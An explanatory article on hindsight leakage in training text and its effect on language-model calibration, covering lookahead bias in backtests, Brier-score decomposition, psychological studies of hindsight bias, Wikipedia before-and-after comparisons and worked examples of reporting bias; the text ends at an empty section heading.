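# Hindsight leakage in human-written text and its effect on model calibration

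## What are hindsight leakage and calibration?

Hindsight leakage occurs when text written by people who already knew an outcome influences a language model's judgement. Much of the human writing that language models learn from is retrospective, such as histories, match reports, obituaries and inquiries into failed companies. Hindsight leakage matters most when a model has to state a probability, because a fair forecast can use only the information available at the time. Calibration is the usual test of such probabilities. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, the events it gives a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time.

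In *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, Sarkar and Vafa (2024) gave Meta's language model Llama 2 the text of an earnings call, in which managers present a quarter's results to investors. The video-call company Zoom had held the call on September 5, 2019, and they asked the model what risks Zoom would face in 2020. Part of the answer was fair, such as a webcam vulnerability that had come to light that summer. But the answer also named the "COVID-19 pandemic", a phrase that did not exist in September 2019. Another risk it mentioned, competition as more companies moved to remote work, is harder to judge because some companies were already doing so. When Sarkar and Vafa repeated the exercise with 1,000 calls from autumn 2019, 6.8% of the answers contained "COVID-19", even though they had instructed the model to consider only information up to the call.

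### Training text, cutoffs and backtests

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Developers train it on a large body of text, adjusting its internal numbers to make the tokens that actually followed more probable. The result is a base model, which has only learned to predict text. Post-training then shapes it into an assistant. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2025) points out that a model trained on text this way learns from retrospective accounts as well as the original news. For example, the training data includes both a company's announcement and the next day's report on its share price, and the model learns the two together.

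A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which little or none of its training text was written. It is not always a single, exact date. Llama 2's base model was trained on text up to September 2022, but its post-training material runs to July 2023. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers publish cutoffs to warn users about outdated answers, not to guarantee anything to people who run forecasting tests. Paleka and colleagues took a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 and told it that its cutoff was November. It then gave November 15 as the date of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. They concede that the model may have guessed, because the press was already discussing a possible meeting in October, but they still advise leaving a margin of a few months after the stated cutoff.

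The cleanest way to test a forecaster is to ask about the future and wait, which can take months or years. Researchers therefore often run a backtest, in which they ask about events that have already resolved as if from an earlier date, called the as-of date. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) gives the example of whether some country will enter a recession by the end of 2023. A model has to reason about the question if its training cutoff falls before the question resolved, but it may simply reproduce the reported outcome if the cutoff falls after. Even if the benchmark question isn't in the training text, any text written between the as-of date and the cutoff can reveal the outcome.

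Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, describe a model's ability to forecast economic values as "non-identified" once the model has seen the realised values. A correct answer is then equally consistent with skill and memory. Each new model learns from later text, so, as *Hindcast* (2026) points out, a question about events after the training cutoff of this year's models can leak into next year's. Models that search the web may also retrieve a page from after the as-of date. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) separates this kind of leakage from knowledge in the model itself.

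### Three effects under one name

The plainest form of hindsight leakage is outcome recall, in which the model has read how an event ended and uses that knowledge. On July 28, 2020, the camera company Kodak announced a US government loan of $765 million to produce ingredients for COVID-19 drugs, and the next day its shares traded up roughly 318%. Gao and colleagues gave Llama 3.3, a later Meta model, only the company's name, its ticker symbol and the date July 29, 2020. They asked whether the share price had gone up or down, and allowed "unknown" as an answer. The model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999. Because the prompt contained no headline, that probability can only have come from associations in the training text. Someone who shows the model the original Kodak headline and counts its favourable reading as a successful forecast may therefore be measuring memory.

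In period association, a date or name leads a model to draw on what people later wrote about that time, even if the model never saw the particular answer. In the Zoom case, the year 2020 is enough to prompt a model to mention the pandemic, whether or not the training text covered how Zoom fared. Sarkar and Vafa also repeated their exercise for the previous year, using calls from autumn 2018 and risks for 2019. "Pandemic" or "disease outbreak" appeared in 2.2% of the answers for 2019 and 8.0% of those for 2020.

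They also suspected a subtler drift towards topics that the pandemic made pressing, such as supply chains. With "supply chain" added to the search terms, the share of matching answers is 19.7% for 2019 and 26.6% for 2020, but most of that rise comes from the pandemic words. The share of answers that mention supply chains without a pandemic rises only from 17.5% to 18.6%, a difference that chance could easily produce in samples of 1,000. This comparison therefore hardly supports the subtler drift, although the shift towards the pandemic itself is clear.

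A model that learned to overstate how foreseeable events were would have picked up a general habit rather than knowledge of any one event. *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark for biased phrasing in news, includes an example of writing that might teach this habit: "It was obvious from the beginning that the policy would fail." In the fair version of the same story, analysts were divided when the policy began, and the critics later proved right. Both versions report the failure, but the biased one leaves out the doubt people had at the time. A model with this habit might give a new policy a 90% chance of failure when similar policies fail 60% of the time. However, *BAIT* describes texts and does not establish whether models pick up the habit from training.

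Only overstated foreseeability would directly harm forecasts of the real future. Nobody has yet written about how next year went, so a model can't recall the outcome or draw on the period's later reputation. Outcome recall and period association mainly make a forecaster look better than it is in tests on past events. They can still harm real forecasts indirectly if someone chooses a model for its backtest score. They can also hide overstated foreseeability in those tests, because a model that recalls the outcome will make forecasts that are both highly confident and correct.

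### An unsettled vocabulary

Economists call the part that spoils tests on past events lookahead bias. Sarkar and Vafa give it an exact form. Write the outcome as

Y = μ + ε

where μ is the best prediction anyone could make from the information available at the as-of date, and ε is the remainder, which nobody could have predicted from it. A forecasting procedure has lookahead bias if its predictions correlate with ε. The term is much older than language models. Banz and Breen (1986), in *Sample-Dependent Results Using Accounting and Market Data*, applied it to studies that used Compustat, a standard database of company accounts. They compared it with a database free of the problem and found significantly different returns for portfolios chosen on the accounting data.

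Computer scientists tend to use the term "leakage", which *Leakage in data mining* (2012) defines as the introduction of information about the target of a prediction that should not legitimately be available. Researchers who study forecasting with language models have since added their own terms. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) uses "foreknowledge bias" for later information that enters through search, and *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) uses "parametric leakage" for outcomes stored in the model's parameters. Zhang and Stadie distinguish "answer leakage", where the model has memorised the outcome, from "evidence leakage", where it has learned later information that correlates with the outcome. These categories are close to outcome recall and period association, respectively.

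"Hindsight" also has more than one technical use. In psychology, hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable once its outcome is known. Bhaowal's (2018) machine-learning conference talk, *Hindsight bias*, was about ordinary data leakage at the software company Salesforce. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, uses "hindsight leakage" for patterns learned in training, such as seasonal trends and recurring events, that might raise a model's confidence without raising its accuracy. Nel offers this as one untested explanation among several for the overconfidence of models on KalshiBench, a benchmark of prediction-market questions. Nel's hindsight leakage resembles overstated foreseeability but differs in its source, since a seasonal pattern can be real and need not come from retrospective writing.

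### Measuring probabilities

Checking calibration requires many forecasts, because a single forecast of 70% is neither right nor wrong. The forecasts are grouped by similar probability, and the events that happened in each group are counted. A reliability diagram plots the observed frequencies against the stated probabilities, and a calibrated forecaster's points lie on its diagonal. An overconfident forecaster gives probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than the observed frequencies justify, and an underconfident forecaster does the reverse.

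Expected calibration error summarizes the diagram in one number. It is the average absolute difference between each group's mean stated probability and its observed frequency, weighted by the number of forecasts in the group.

The Brier score measures error forecast by forecast. With p for the stated probability and y for the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), it is the mean of the squared differences:

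Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²

A lower score is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Counting correct answers would lose information that this score keeps. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) gives the example of two models that assign probabilities of 0.55 and 0.95 to the same event. Both in effect answer "yes", but with very different confidence.

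Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split the score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the observed frequency in each group, so a low value is good, despite the name. Resolution is the average squared difference between each group's observed frequency and the overall frequency. It is high when the forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not. Uncertainty depends only on the questions and equals b(1 − b), where b is the fraction of all the events that happened.

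The split comes from calculating the error within each group of forecasts. If a group has stated probability f and observed frequency o, its mean squared error is (f − o)² + o(1 − o). Averaged over all forecasts, the first term is reliability, and the second is uncertainty, b(1 − b), minus resolution, the variance of the group frequencies around b.

### Ten forecasts by hand

Suppose three forecasters, Flat, Careful and Bold, answer the same ten questions, and five of the events happen. Flat always gives 50%. Careful and Bold sort the questions into the same two groups, but Bold states more extreme probabilities. Each cell gives the forecast, with its squared error in brackets.

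| Question | Outcome | Flat | Careful | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 (0.25) | 0.80 (0.04) | 0.95 (0.0025) |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 (0.25) | 0.80 (0.04) | 0.95 (0.0025) |
| 3 | 1 | 0.50 (0.25) | 0.80 (0.04) | 0.95 (0.0025) |
| 4 | 1 | 0.50 (0.25) | 0.80 (0.04) | 0.95 (0.0025) |
| 5 | 0 | 0.50 (0.25) | 0.80 (0.64) | 0.95 (0.9025) |
| 6 | 1 | 0.50 (0.25) | 0.20 (0.64) | 0.05 (0.9025) |
| 7 | 0 | 0.50 (0.25) | 0.20 (0.04) | 0.05 (0.0025) |
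| 8 | 0 | 0.50 (0.25) | 0.20 (0.04) | 0.05 (0.0025) |
| 9 | 0 | 0.50 (0.25) | 0.20 (0.04) | 0.05 (0.0025) |
| 10 | 0 | 0.50 (0.25) | 0.20 (0.04) | 0.05 (0.0025) |
| Brier score | | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.1825 |

Flat is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about any particular question. Its reliability and resolution are both 0, so its score equals the uncertainty term, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Careful is also calibrated, because four of the five events it put at 80% happened, as did one of the five it put at 20%. The observed frequency in each group differs from the overall frequency by 0.3, so resolution is 0.3² = 0.09 and the score is 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16. Bold has the same resolution, but its forecasts miss the observed frequency by 0.15 in each group. This adds a reliability term of 0.15² = 0.0225 and gives an expected calibration error of 0.15.

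Bold is informative and overconfident, and still beats Flat, so a Brier score better than that of the base rate (the overall frequency of the events) does not rule out overconfidence. Telling overconfidence from underconfidence requires the signs of the gaps, because the Brier score and calibration error can be the same for both. A forecaster who gave 65% and 35% to the same groups would be underconfident and earn exactly Bold's Brier score and calibration error. Ten forecasts are also far too few to establish that a forecaster is overconfident, since five events with a true chance of 95% will include at least one that doesn't happen about 23% of the time.

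If Bold makes the same forecasts in a less predictable world, where only three of the first five events happen and two of the last five do, resolution falls to 0.01 and reliability rises to 0.1225. The Brier score becomes 0.3625, much worse than Flat's. A model that overstates how foreseeable events are would be miscalibrated in this way on new events, because its probabilities would suit a more predictable world than the real one. In a backtest, by contrast, a model that recalled every outcome would give a 1 to each event that happened and a 0 to each that didn't, for a Brier score of 0 and perfect calibration.

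Judging by calibration alone can also rank the less useful forecaster higher. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. Giving each cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated. Giving 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to everyone else is less well calibrated on these 100 questions but more useful. The second forecast does get the better Brier score, about 0.0085 against 0.0099 (lower is better). Both scores are far below Careful's 0.16 only because most cardinals are easy to rule out, so a Brier score means little without the base rate of its questions.

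Li and colleagues asked Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, questions from the betting exchange Polymarket without letting it search for information. On events after the cutoff, its reliability was 0.012, its resolution was 0.034 and the uncertainty was 0.215, which gives a Brier score of 0.193. The model was fairly well calibrated but only weakly informative. Always stating the base rate would have scored 0.215, so its forecasts removed about a tenth of that error.

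## Does writing after the event make it look more predictable than it was?

Retrospective writing could teach a model to overestimate predictability only if it makes outcomes look more predictable than they were. Psychologists have good evidence that people who know an outcome overestimate how predictable it was. There is less evidence that this bias also appears in what people write, and most of it comes from accounts of disasters.

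### Fischhoff's experiments

The classic evidence comes from *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper. In three experiments, students in Israel read passages of about 150 words on events they were unlikely to know. One passage, on the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal, gave reasons to expect either side to do well. For example, the Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they were brave and the mountains suited their raids.

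Fischhoff randomly assigned the readers to five groups. One group read only the passage. The other four read it with a final sentence that presented one of four outcomes as what had really happened. Each group was given a different outcome, so three of the four read something false. Everyone then divided 100% probability among the four outcomes, based on the passage. The table gives the mean answers of 100 English-speaking students, 20 in each group.

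| Outcome given to readers | British victory | Gurkha victory | Stalemate, no peace settlement | Stalemate, peace settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.8% | 21.3% | 32.3% | 12.3% |
| British victory | **57.2%** | 14.3% | 15.3% | 13.4% |
| Gurkha victory | 30.3% | **38.4%** | 20.4% | 10.5% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 25.7% | 17.0% | **48.0%** | 9.9% |
| Stalemate, peace settlement | 33.0% | 15.8% | 24.3% | **27.0%** |

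In every column, the readers who believed that outcome had happened gave it the highest probability. Fischhoff also used a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two psychotherapy cases, which made 24 comparisons in all. Reporting an outcome raised its mean probability every time, by 3.6 to 23.4 percentage points and by 10.8 on average. It roughly doubled the odds (the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't). For a British victory, the odds rose from about 0.51 to 1.34. But only 2.1% of those who had read an outcome gave it a probability of 100%.

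Readers also rated the relevance of each fact in the passage on a seven-point scale. One fact was that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Hebrew-speaking students who believed the British had won gave it a mean rating of 5.78, compared with 4.11 from those who believed the Gurkhas had won and 4.28 from those who did not know the outcome. Fischhoff connects such shifts with the historian R. H. Tawney's remark that historians make an existing order seem inevitable by "dragging into prominence the forces which have triumphed".

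Raising an estimate after learning the outcome can be reasonable. Suppose someone knows of four wars just like this one, two of which the Gurkhas won. If they learn that the Gurkhas won this one too, they could raise their estimate from 50% to 60%, since the Gurkhas have now won three out of five. Fischhoff accepts that this kind of learning might partly explain the results of the first experiment.

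The second experiment is harder to explain that way, because Fischhoff asked 80 other students to answer as they would have if they had not known the outcome. Their answers should then have matched those of the uninformed readers, but they rated the reported outcome 9.2 points more likely on average, and higher in 13 of 16 comparisons. The Gurkha war showed little of this effect. For three of its four outcomes, the informed readers came within three points of the uninformed ones, and Fischhoff could offer no explanation except sampling error.

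In the third experiment, 94 students guessed how other students, who did not know the outcome, had answered. Those who had read an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher for it than those who hadn't. Historians and accident investigators face a similar task, since they have to judge what people could have known at the time.

Later attempts to repeat these experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success and two failures. Chen and colleagues succeeded in 2021, when they repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a difference of 0.60 standard deviations. The two failures, from 2024 and 2025, also tested whether depressive symptoms affect the bias. The 2024 study found no significant difference between judgements with and without hindsight, which does not show that there is none, but the 2025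 study concluded that Fischhoff's experiment replicates poorly. The 2021 result deserves considerable weight because it comes from the experiment in which legitimate learning is the least plausible explanation. Two meta-analyses, from 1991 and 2004, also support hindsight bias across many other studies. Still, Fischhoff's own results for the Gurkha war suggest that the size of the effect in any one passage is uncertain.

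### Memory, inevitability and foreseeability

Blank and colleagues argued in 2008 that "hindsight bias" covers three separate processes. von der Beck's 2018 doctoral dissertation, *I knew it all along*, illustrates them with examples such as a car accident on an icy road. In memory distortion, someone who had thought an accident unlikely remembers having thought it likely. An impression of inevitability is the belief that the crash was bound to happen given the state of the roads. An impression of foreseeability is the belief that one could have predicted it: "I knew it was too dangerous to drive."

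Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth observed memory distortion directly in 1972. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union, they asked people for the probabilities of various events, such as a meeting with Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their answers. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not. This made their forecasts look better than they were. Events they had called very unlikely happened more often than their forecasts implied, but almost none of the events they remembered calling unlikely had happened.

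The three processes can occur separately. For example, a person can remember a wrong election forecast perfectly and still feel that the result was inevitable. An article written after the event usually doesn't include a forecast its author made beforehand, so it is more likely to convey inevitability or foreseeability than a distorted memory. Inevitability is more relevant to forecasting because it is a belief about how likely the event was. Foreseeability, in the psychologists' narrower sense, is a belief about what someone could have known, and it matters more for blame. Despite its name, the overstated foreseeability that a model might learn is therefore closer to what psychologists call inevitability.

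### How an explanation makes an outcome look likely

According to causal model theory, which Nestler, Blank and von Collani proposed in 2008, hindsight bias arises when people try to explain an outcome they already know. They tend to look for earlier facts that fit the outcome, and they give these more weight than facts that pointed elsewhere. The outcome then looks likely in the causal account they build, because little in that account could have led to anything else. After a crash on an icy road, for instance, an investigator may accurately list the ice, the speed and the worn tyres, but overestimate how likely the crash was because they did not consider how many similar cars got home that night.

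If the theory is right, people who can't find an explanation shouldn't show the bias. Von der Beck cites studies that found this, and others in which the bias grew when causes were easier to find. Thinking about how things could have turned out differently has repeatedly reduced it. Fischhoff suggested other mechanisms in 1975. People might start from 100% for the known outcome and adjust downwards too little. Or they might reason backwards from the outcome, like someone who solves a maze from its exit and never notices the wrong turns. Fischhoff preferred a simpler account, in which people merge the outcome with everything else they know as soon as they hear it, which would explain why they find it so hard to ignore.

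Von der Beck tested whether hindsight bias requires a known outcome. In March 2014, days after Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 disappeared, 432 people gave probabilities for several possible explanations. A year later, 100 of them answered again. The plane was still missing, and no new information about what had happened on board had emerged. Among the 42 people who gave their current view, the mean probability of a technical failure had risen from 20% to 50%. The other 58 tried to reproduce their original answers. They had given a technical failure 21% on average in 2014, but now reported 41%.

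A laboratory study about a missing ferry found a similar shift, with no significant difference between people who only had reason to suspect a cause and people who had learned that it was the true cause. Both studies mainly concern memory, and neither examined writing. But they fit the idea that a convincing explanation can produce the bias even when the outcome isn't known. If that holds for writers too, even an article written before the facts are settled could overstate how predictable events were.

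### Wikipedia before and after the event

To test whether the bias affects written text, researchers need accounts of the same subject from before and after an event. Wikipedia is useful for this because it keeps every earlier version of its articles. Its rules are supposed to prevent bias by requiring editors to use verifiable information from reliable sources, avoid original research and write from a neutral point of view. However, an article can follow all these rules and still favour facts that fit the outcome.

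Aileen Oeberst, von der Beck and colleagues made this comparison in a 2018 paper, which von der Beck reproduces in the dissertation. They chose 33 events covered in the German Wikipedia, in six categories: elections, official decisions, personal decisions, disasters, sports events and scientific discoveries. For each event they took the last version of the article before it happened, the first version that mentioned the outcome, and the version from eight weeks later. Ten coders then rated each of the 99 versions from 1 to 5 for how strongly it suggested that a particular event was likely.

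Only the disaster articles changed significantly on this measure. Their ratings were higher after eight weeks than before the disaster, but the first version after the disaster was rated no differently from the last one before it. This delay suggests that adding the outcome was not enough to raise the ratings, and that they rose as editors added explanations. The result fits causal model theory well, but it rests on six articles and was barely significant (p = 0.04).

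The researchers also used a program to count words associated with causes, certainty, tentativeness, insight and discrepancy. The share of such words rose from 3.15% before the event to 3.49% eight weeks after it, and the increase did not differ significantly between categories. This rise is hard to interpret. It could reflect a weak hindsight bias in every category, but the measure counts words of doubt such as "maybe" together with words of certainty such as "always", so a more cautious article could also score higher. The coders' count of explicit hindsight phrases, such as a remark that the event was not surprising, did not rise. It averaged 0.68 per article before the event and 0.51 eight weeks later, a difference that was not significant.

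The article on the Fukushima nuclear plant shows how a text can change without such phrases. An earthquake and tsunami wrecked the plant in March 2011. The version from eight weeks later strongly suggested that a disaster had been likely, while the version from just before did not. Most of the difference came from information that was known before the accident but missing from the earlier version, such as the risks of that type of reactor. Each of these added statements could be accurate and well sourced.

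### From writer to text to reader

The field study had no data on what the Wikipedia editors themselves believed, so the same research programme also included a laboratory experiment. Its 176 participants received eleven short, invented newspaper reports about a dam in Spain, and some also learned that the dam had collapsed. Working alone or with others, they then wrote Wikipedia-style articles following Wikipedia's usual guidelines. Three raters, who did not know which writers had learned of the collapse, judged how likely, inevitable and foreseeable each article made a disaster seem.

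On a scale from 1 to 5, articles by authors who knew of the collapse scored 2.49 on average, against 1.92 for the rest. The difference is about three-quarters of a standard deviation, but both averages are below the middle of the scale. Articles also scored higher when their authors thought the collapse had been more likely and inevitable. Writing together made no significant difference. The experiment is the clearest evidence that outcome knowledge can alter a text, because the authors in both conditions worked from the same reports, but it covers only one imaginary disaster.

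A further experiment tested whether a biased text affects its readers. It used an accident at the Sayano-Shushenskaya hydroelectric plant in Russia, and none of the 135 participants had known about the accident beforehand. Some read general information about the plant, others also learned of the accident, and a third group learned of it and then read the Wikipedia article from after the event. People who read the article judged the accident more inevitable than those who had only learned that it happened, by 0.62 standard deviations. They also judged it more likely and more foreseeable, but those differences were not statistically significant.

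Von der Beck and colleagues then tested 446 people in six countries, most of whom already knew the outcome. Each person read the Fukushima article either as it stood just before the disaster or as it stood eight weeks after. Those who read the later version rated the accident about 1.2 points more likely on an 11-point scale and 0.27 points more foreseeable on a five-point scale than those who read the earlier one. The two groups did not differ significantly in how inevitable they rated the accident.

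A second study, with 59 Americans and 85 Vietnamese, again found higher ratings of likelihood and foreseeability with the later article, but only among the Americans. Their mean likelihood rating was 7.80 with the later article and 6.69 with the earlier one. The Vietnamese means were 5.19 and 4.88, which did not differ significantly, and translating the material into Vietnamese had not removed the contrast. Von der Beck suggests that the Vietnamese may have followed the disaster more closely and so had already settled on an explanation, but did not test this.

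The reading studies therefore show that an article can make an event look more predictable, but the impression that changed differed between them. The power plant article made its event seem more inevitable, while the Fukushima article made the disaster seem more likely and more foreseeable. It is also hard to tell how much of the increase is bias, a problem similar to the one Fischhoff raised about the first experiment. A reader who learns that a type of reactor had known risks has a good reason to think an accident more likely. To call the whole increase a bias, researchers would have to know how likely the accident really was, and there is no agreed way to find that out for a single event.

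### Disasters but not elections

The 2018 study found no significant change in the coders' ratings for elections, sports events, decisions or scientific discoveries, but with only five or six events in each category, it could easily have missed a small change. Oeberst, von der Beck and colleagues (2019), in *Wikipedia outperforms individuals when it comes to hindsight bias*, therefore looked at a single state election in more detail. They surveyed some people before and after the result and had others rate the versions of the Wikipedia article from those times. The people surveyed showed hindsight bias, but the article did not. A Bayesian analysis gave substantial support to the hypothesis that the article was unbiased, which is stronger evidence than failing to find a bias. The researchers also controlled for the raters' own hindsight bias, since raters who knew the result might have read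 it into the text.

It isn't clear why Wikipedia did better. Leibniz-Gemeinschaft's *Collaborative Biases*, the final report of the project behind several of these studies, describes collaboratively written accounts as less biased than individual ones, but working together did not help in the dam experiment. Another possible reason, also from the report, is Wikipedia's neutrality rule, which made articles more balanced in field and experimental studies, while the verifiability rule only added references. But the writers in the dam experiment also had instructions to follow Wikipedia's guidelines, and knowledge of the collapse still affected what they wrote.

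An article's subject may affect hindsight bias more than its number of authors does. People feel a strong need to explain disasters, partly because they want to prevent the next one, whereas editors can update an election article by adding the winner and the vote shares. *What Determines Hindsight Bias in Written Work?* (Meuer, Nestler and Oeberst, 2023) investigates the conditions behind the bias more directly, with one field study and three experiments in the context of Wikipedia.

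The evidence suggests that writing is most likely to overstate predictability when it explains a bad outcome some time afterwards, which makes it hard to argue that a training corpus is biased throughout. A model could still learn an election's outcome from a bare report of the result, but it would not necessarily learn that the winner was bound to win. The amount of text written after an event is therefore a poor measure of how much a model could learn from it to overstate predictability.

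On the other hand, Wikipedia may have less hindsight bias than other writing because it has a rule of neutrality. Memoirs, opinion columns and books about why companies succeed have no such rule, and their writers often set out to explain an outcome. These studies did not measure such writing, so they can't establish how biased a typical corpus is in either direction. They also don't cover selective reporting, a separate distortion that arises because people rarely write articles about why a dam held.

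### Hindsight language in the news

*BAIT*, the 2026 benchmark for biased phrasing, comes closer to measuring hindsight, though in another kind of text. Its guide for annotators defines hindsight bias as presenting a known outcome as obvious or predictable beforehand, in a way that understates the uncertainty at the time. Typical signs are phrases such as "it was inevitable" and blame that assumes people could have known the outcome. Citing early warnings while ignoring the doubts of the time also counts.

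Two trained annotators checked 50 English news articles for hindsight language, and a third settled their disagreements. They found it in 11 articles (22%), in 19 passages that averaged about 13 words each and made up less than 1% of the text. The annotators agreed fairly well on which articles contained it, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.63 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). They agreed much less on exactly where it was. The overlap between their marked passages was 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, the lowest score among the nine biases in the benchmark.

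We can't assume the 22% applies to news in general, because the 50 articles were randomly sampled from a collection of 523 that other researchers had assembled to study persuasion techniques, on subjects such as COVID-19, climate change, migration and the war in Ukraine. Even for that collection, the sample is small enough that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 13% to 35%. *BAIT* also has no earlier versions of the articles to compare, so it can't establish whether the language became more common once outcomes were known. And its annotators had to mark particular words, so they could miss a text like the later Fukushima article, which made the disaster look predictable mainly through its selection of facts.

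Counting hindsight language in a larger set of articles would probably require a model to mark it, and current models tend to miss it. Given ten annotated articles as examples, the six models tested in *BAIT* found hindsight language in an average of 7.5 of the 50 articles, while the annotators found it in 11. Claude Opus 4.8 found it in only 1.7. The models were given one-line definitions instead of the annotators' full guide, so better instructions might help. Without better instructions, an automatic search of a training corpus would probably undercount even the explicit phrases.

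## How could training on such writing distort a model's probabilities?

Developers train a base model by lowering its log loss, also known as cross-entropy loss. For each token in the training text, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token based on the preceding text. The loss is 0.69 when p is 50% and 4.6 when p is 1%, so a confident mistake produces a large loss.

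Suppose that many texts begin in the same way, and a fraction q of them go on to report a crisis. If the model gives that continuation a probability p, its average loss is

L(p) = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

The slope of this curve is (p − q) / (p(1 − p)), which is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it, so the loss is lowest at p = q. Here q is how often the texts report a crisis, and the formula does not depend on how often crises happen. A perfectly trained model would therefore be calibrated to its corpus. It would also be calibrated to the world only if, as *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) puts it, the training data are representative of the task.

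Real training falls short of this ideal. Developers can only search among models of a certain size and design, and the one with the lowest loss may be badly calibrated even if the search included calibrated ones (*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, 2023). Base models still tend to be well calibrated, and Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. A model that is right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence is 70% could lower its loss by reducing its confidence on those questions. They proved that a model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss, and they conjecture that ordinary training finds the adjustments that are easy to learn.

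To test this, researchers sampled 50 answers per question to many trivia and maths questions, and took the fraction that matched the most common answer as the model's confidence. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, but they became underconfident on the maths questions when they reasoned step by step first.

This is good evidence about trivia, but it may not carry over to forecasts. The training text often contains the answer to a trivia question. The theory also requires that no easy improvements remain on the kind of question being tested. Nakkiran and colleagues assume this for kinds that make up a reasonable share of the training text, but questions about events that haven't happened yet may not make up that much of it. If the texts about past events are a skewed sample, a model can match them perfectly and still be wrong about the next event.

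### Events that leave no text

Take an event that happens on 100 out of 1,000 occasions, so its true probability is 10%. Writers cover all 100, but they cover only 90 of the 900 occasions when it didn't happen. The event then happens in 100 of the 190 texts, or 53%. These numbers are invented to illustrate the mechanism. The general rule is simplest in odds:

odds in the text = odds in the world × (share of occurrences reported ÷ share of non-occurrences reported)

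Here the actual odds of the event are 1/9, and writers are ten times as likely to report an occurrence as a non-occurrence, so the odds in the text are 10/9.

A model that gave 53% to every new occasion would have an expected Brier score of 0.27. This is worse than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%, and much worse than the 0.09 it would get by always giving the correct answer, 10%. The model would be underconfident, because 53% is closer to 50% than 10% is. If the true probability were 50%, the same reporting would raise the model's answer to 91%, which is overconfident. Selective reporting therefore inflates the probability a model gives to the newsworthy outcome, but only sometimes makes the model overconfident.

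Even reporters with no hindsight bias would produce this distortion, because, as Paleka and colleagues point out, they rarely write about uninteresting things that unsurprisingly failed to happen.

Researchers who study language call this reporting bias. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) cites an example from Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in which news text mentions plane crashes far more than motorcycle crashes, although motorcycle crashes may be more common. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) concludes that how often people describe an event does not reliably indicate how often it happens. Language models have trouble telling likely events from unlikely ones, and the paper suggests this may be because unlikely events are overrepresented in text.

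Much of the direct testing of models has been about colours, because researchers can check those easily. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found that people mention an object's colour less often when it has one typical colour than when it comes in several, as expected if people leave out the obvious. Smaller models such as GPT-2 amplified this bias. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, then asked much larger models, including GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, for the typical colours of objects. They concluded that very large models can overcome some kinds of reporting bias.

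That result is encouraging, but the frequency of events is probably harder to learn. Someone has written that bananas are yellow, and a large model can learn the color from that text. In the example above, 810 of the 900 uneventful occasions left no text. A model could recover the true rate only from sources that count both outcomes, such as official statistics.

### Warning signs that writers remember

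The second distortion can arise even if writers cover every occasion. In another invented example, 200 of 2,000 periods end in a crisis and the other 1,800 stay quiet. A warning sign, such as a rapid rise in lending, is present before 30% of the crises and in 15% of the quiet periods. After a crisis, writers look for causes, and they mention the sign in 90% of the cases where it was present. After a quiet period, they have little reason to mention it and do so in only 10% of the cases where it was present.

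| | Crises | Quiet periods | Share that are crises |
|---|---|---|---|
| All periods | 200 | 1,800 | 10% |
| Sign present | 60 | 270 | 18% |
| Sign present and mentioned | 54 | 27 | 67% |

In the world, the sign is twice as common before a crisis as in a quiet period. In the text it is 18 times as common, because 27% of the accounts of crises mention it (0.30 × 0.90), compared with 1.5% of the accounts of quiet periods (0.15 × 0.10). Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds of a crisis, 1/9, by the relevant ratio, which gives odds of 2/9 in the world (a probability of 18%) and 2 in the text (67%).

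Every sentence in this corpus could be true. Wikipedia's Fukushima article changed in much the same way after the accident. The Wikipedia studies support the direction of the effect but don't provide the two rates of mention, so the real ratio could be far smaller than 18.

Suppose a model has learned the text's version and forecasts 2,000 new periods, and its users tell it about the sign whenever it is present. When the sign is present, the model gives a crisis a 67% probability, but the true figure is 18%. When the sign is absent, it gives 7.6%, close to the true 8.4%. Its expected Brier score is about 0.128, worse than the 0.09 it would get by ignoring the sign and always answering 10%. This is a simple case of overstated foreseeability, in which the model gives far too much weight to a sign that is real evidence.

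The two distortions multiply. If writers also covered only a tenth of the quiet periods, the odds of a crisis in the text would be 1/9 × 10 × 18 = 20, and the model would assign it a probability of 95%.

### How much of a corpus is retrospective?

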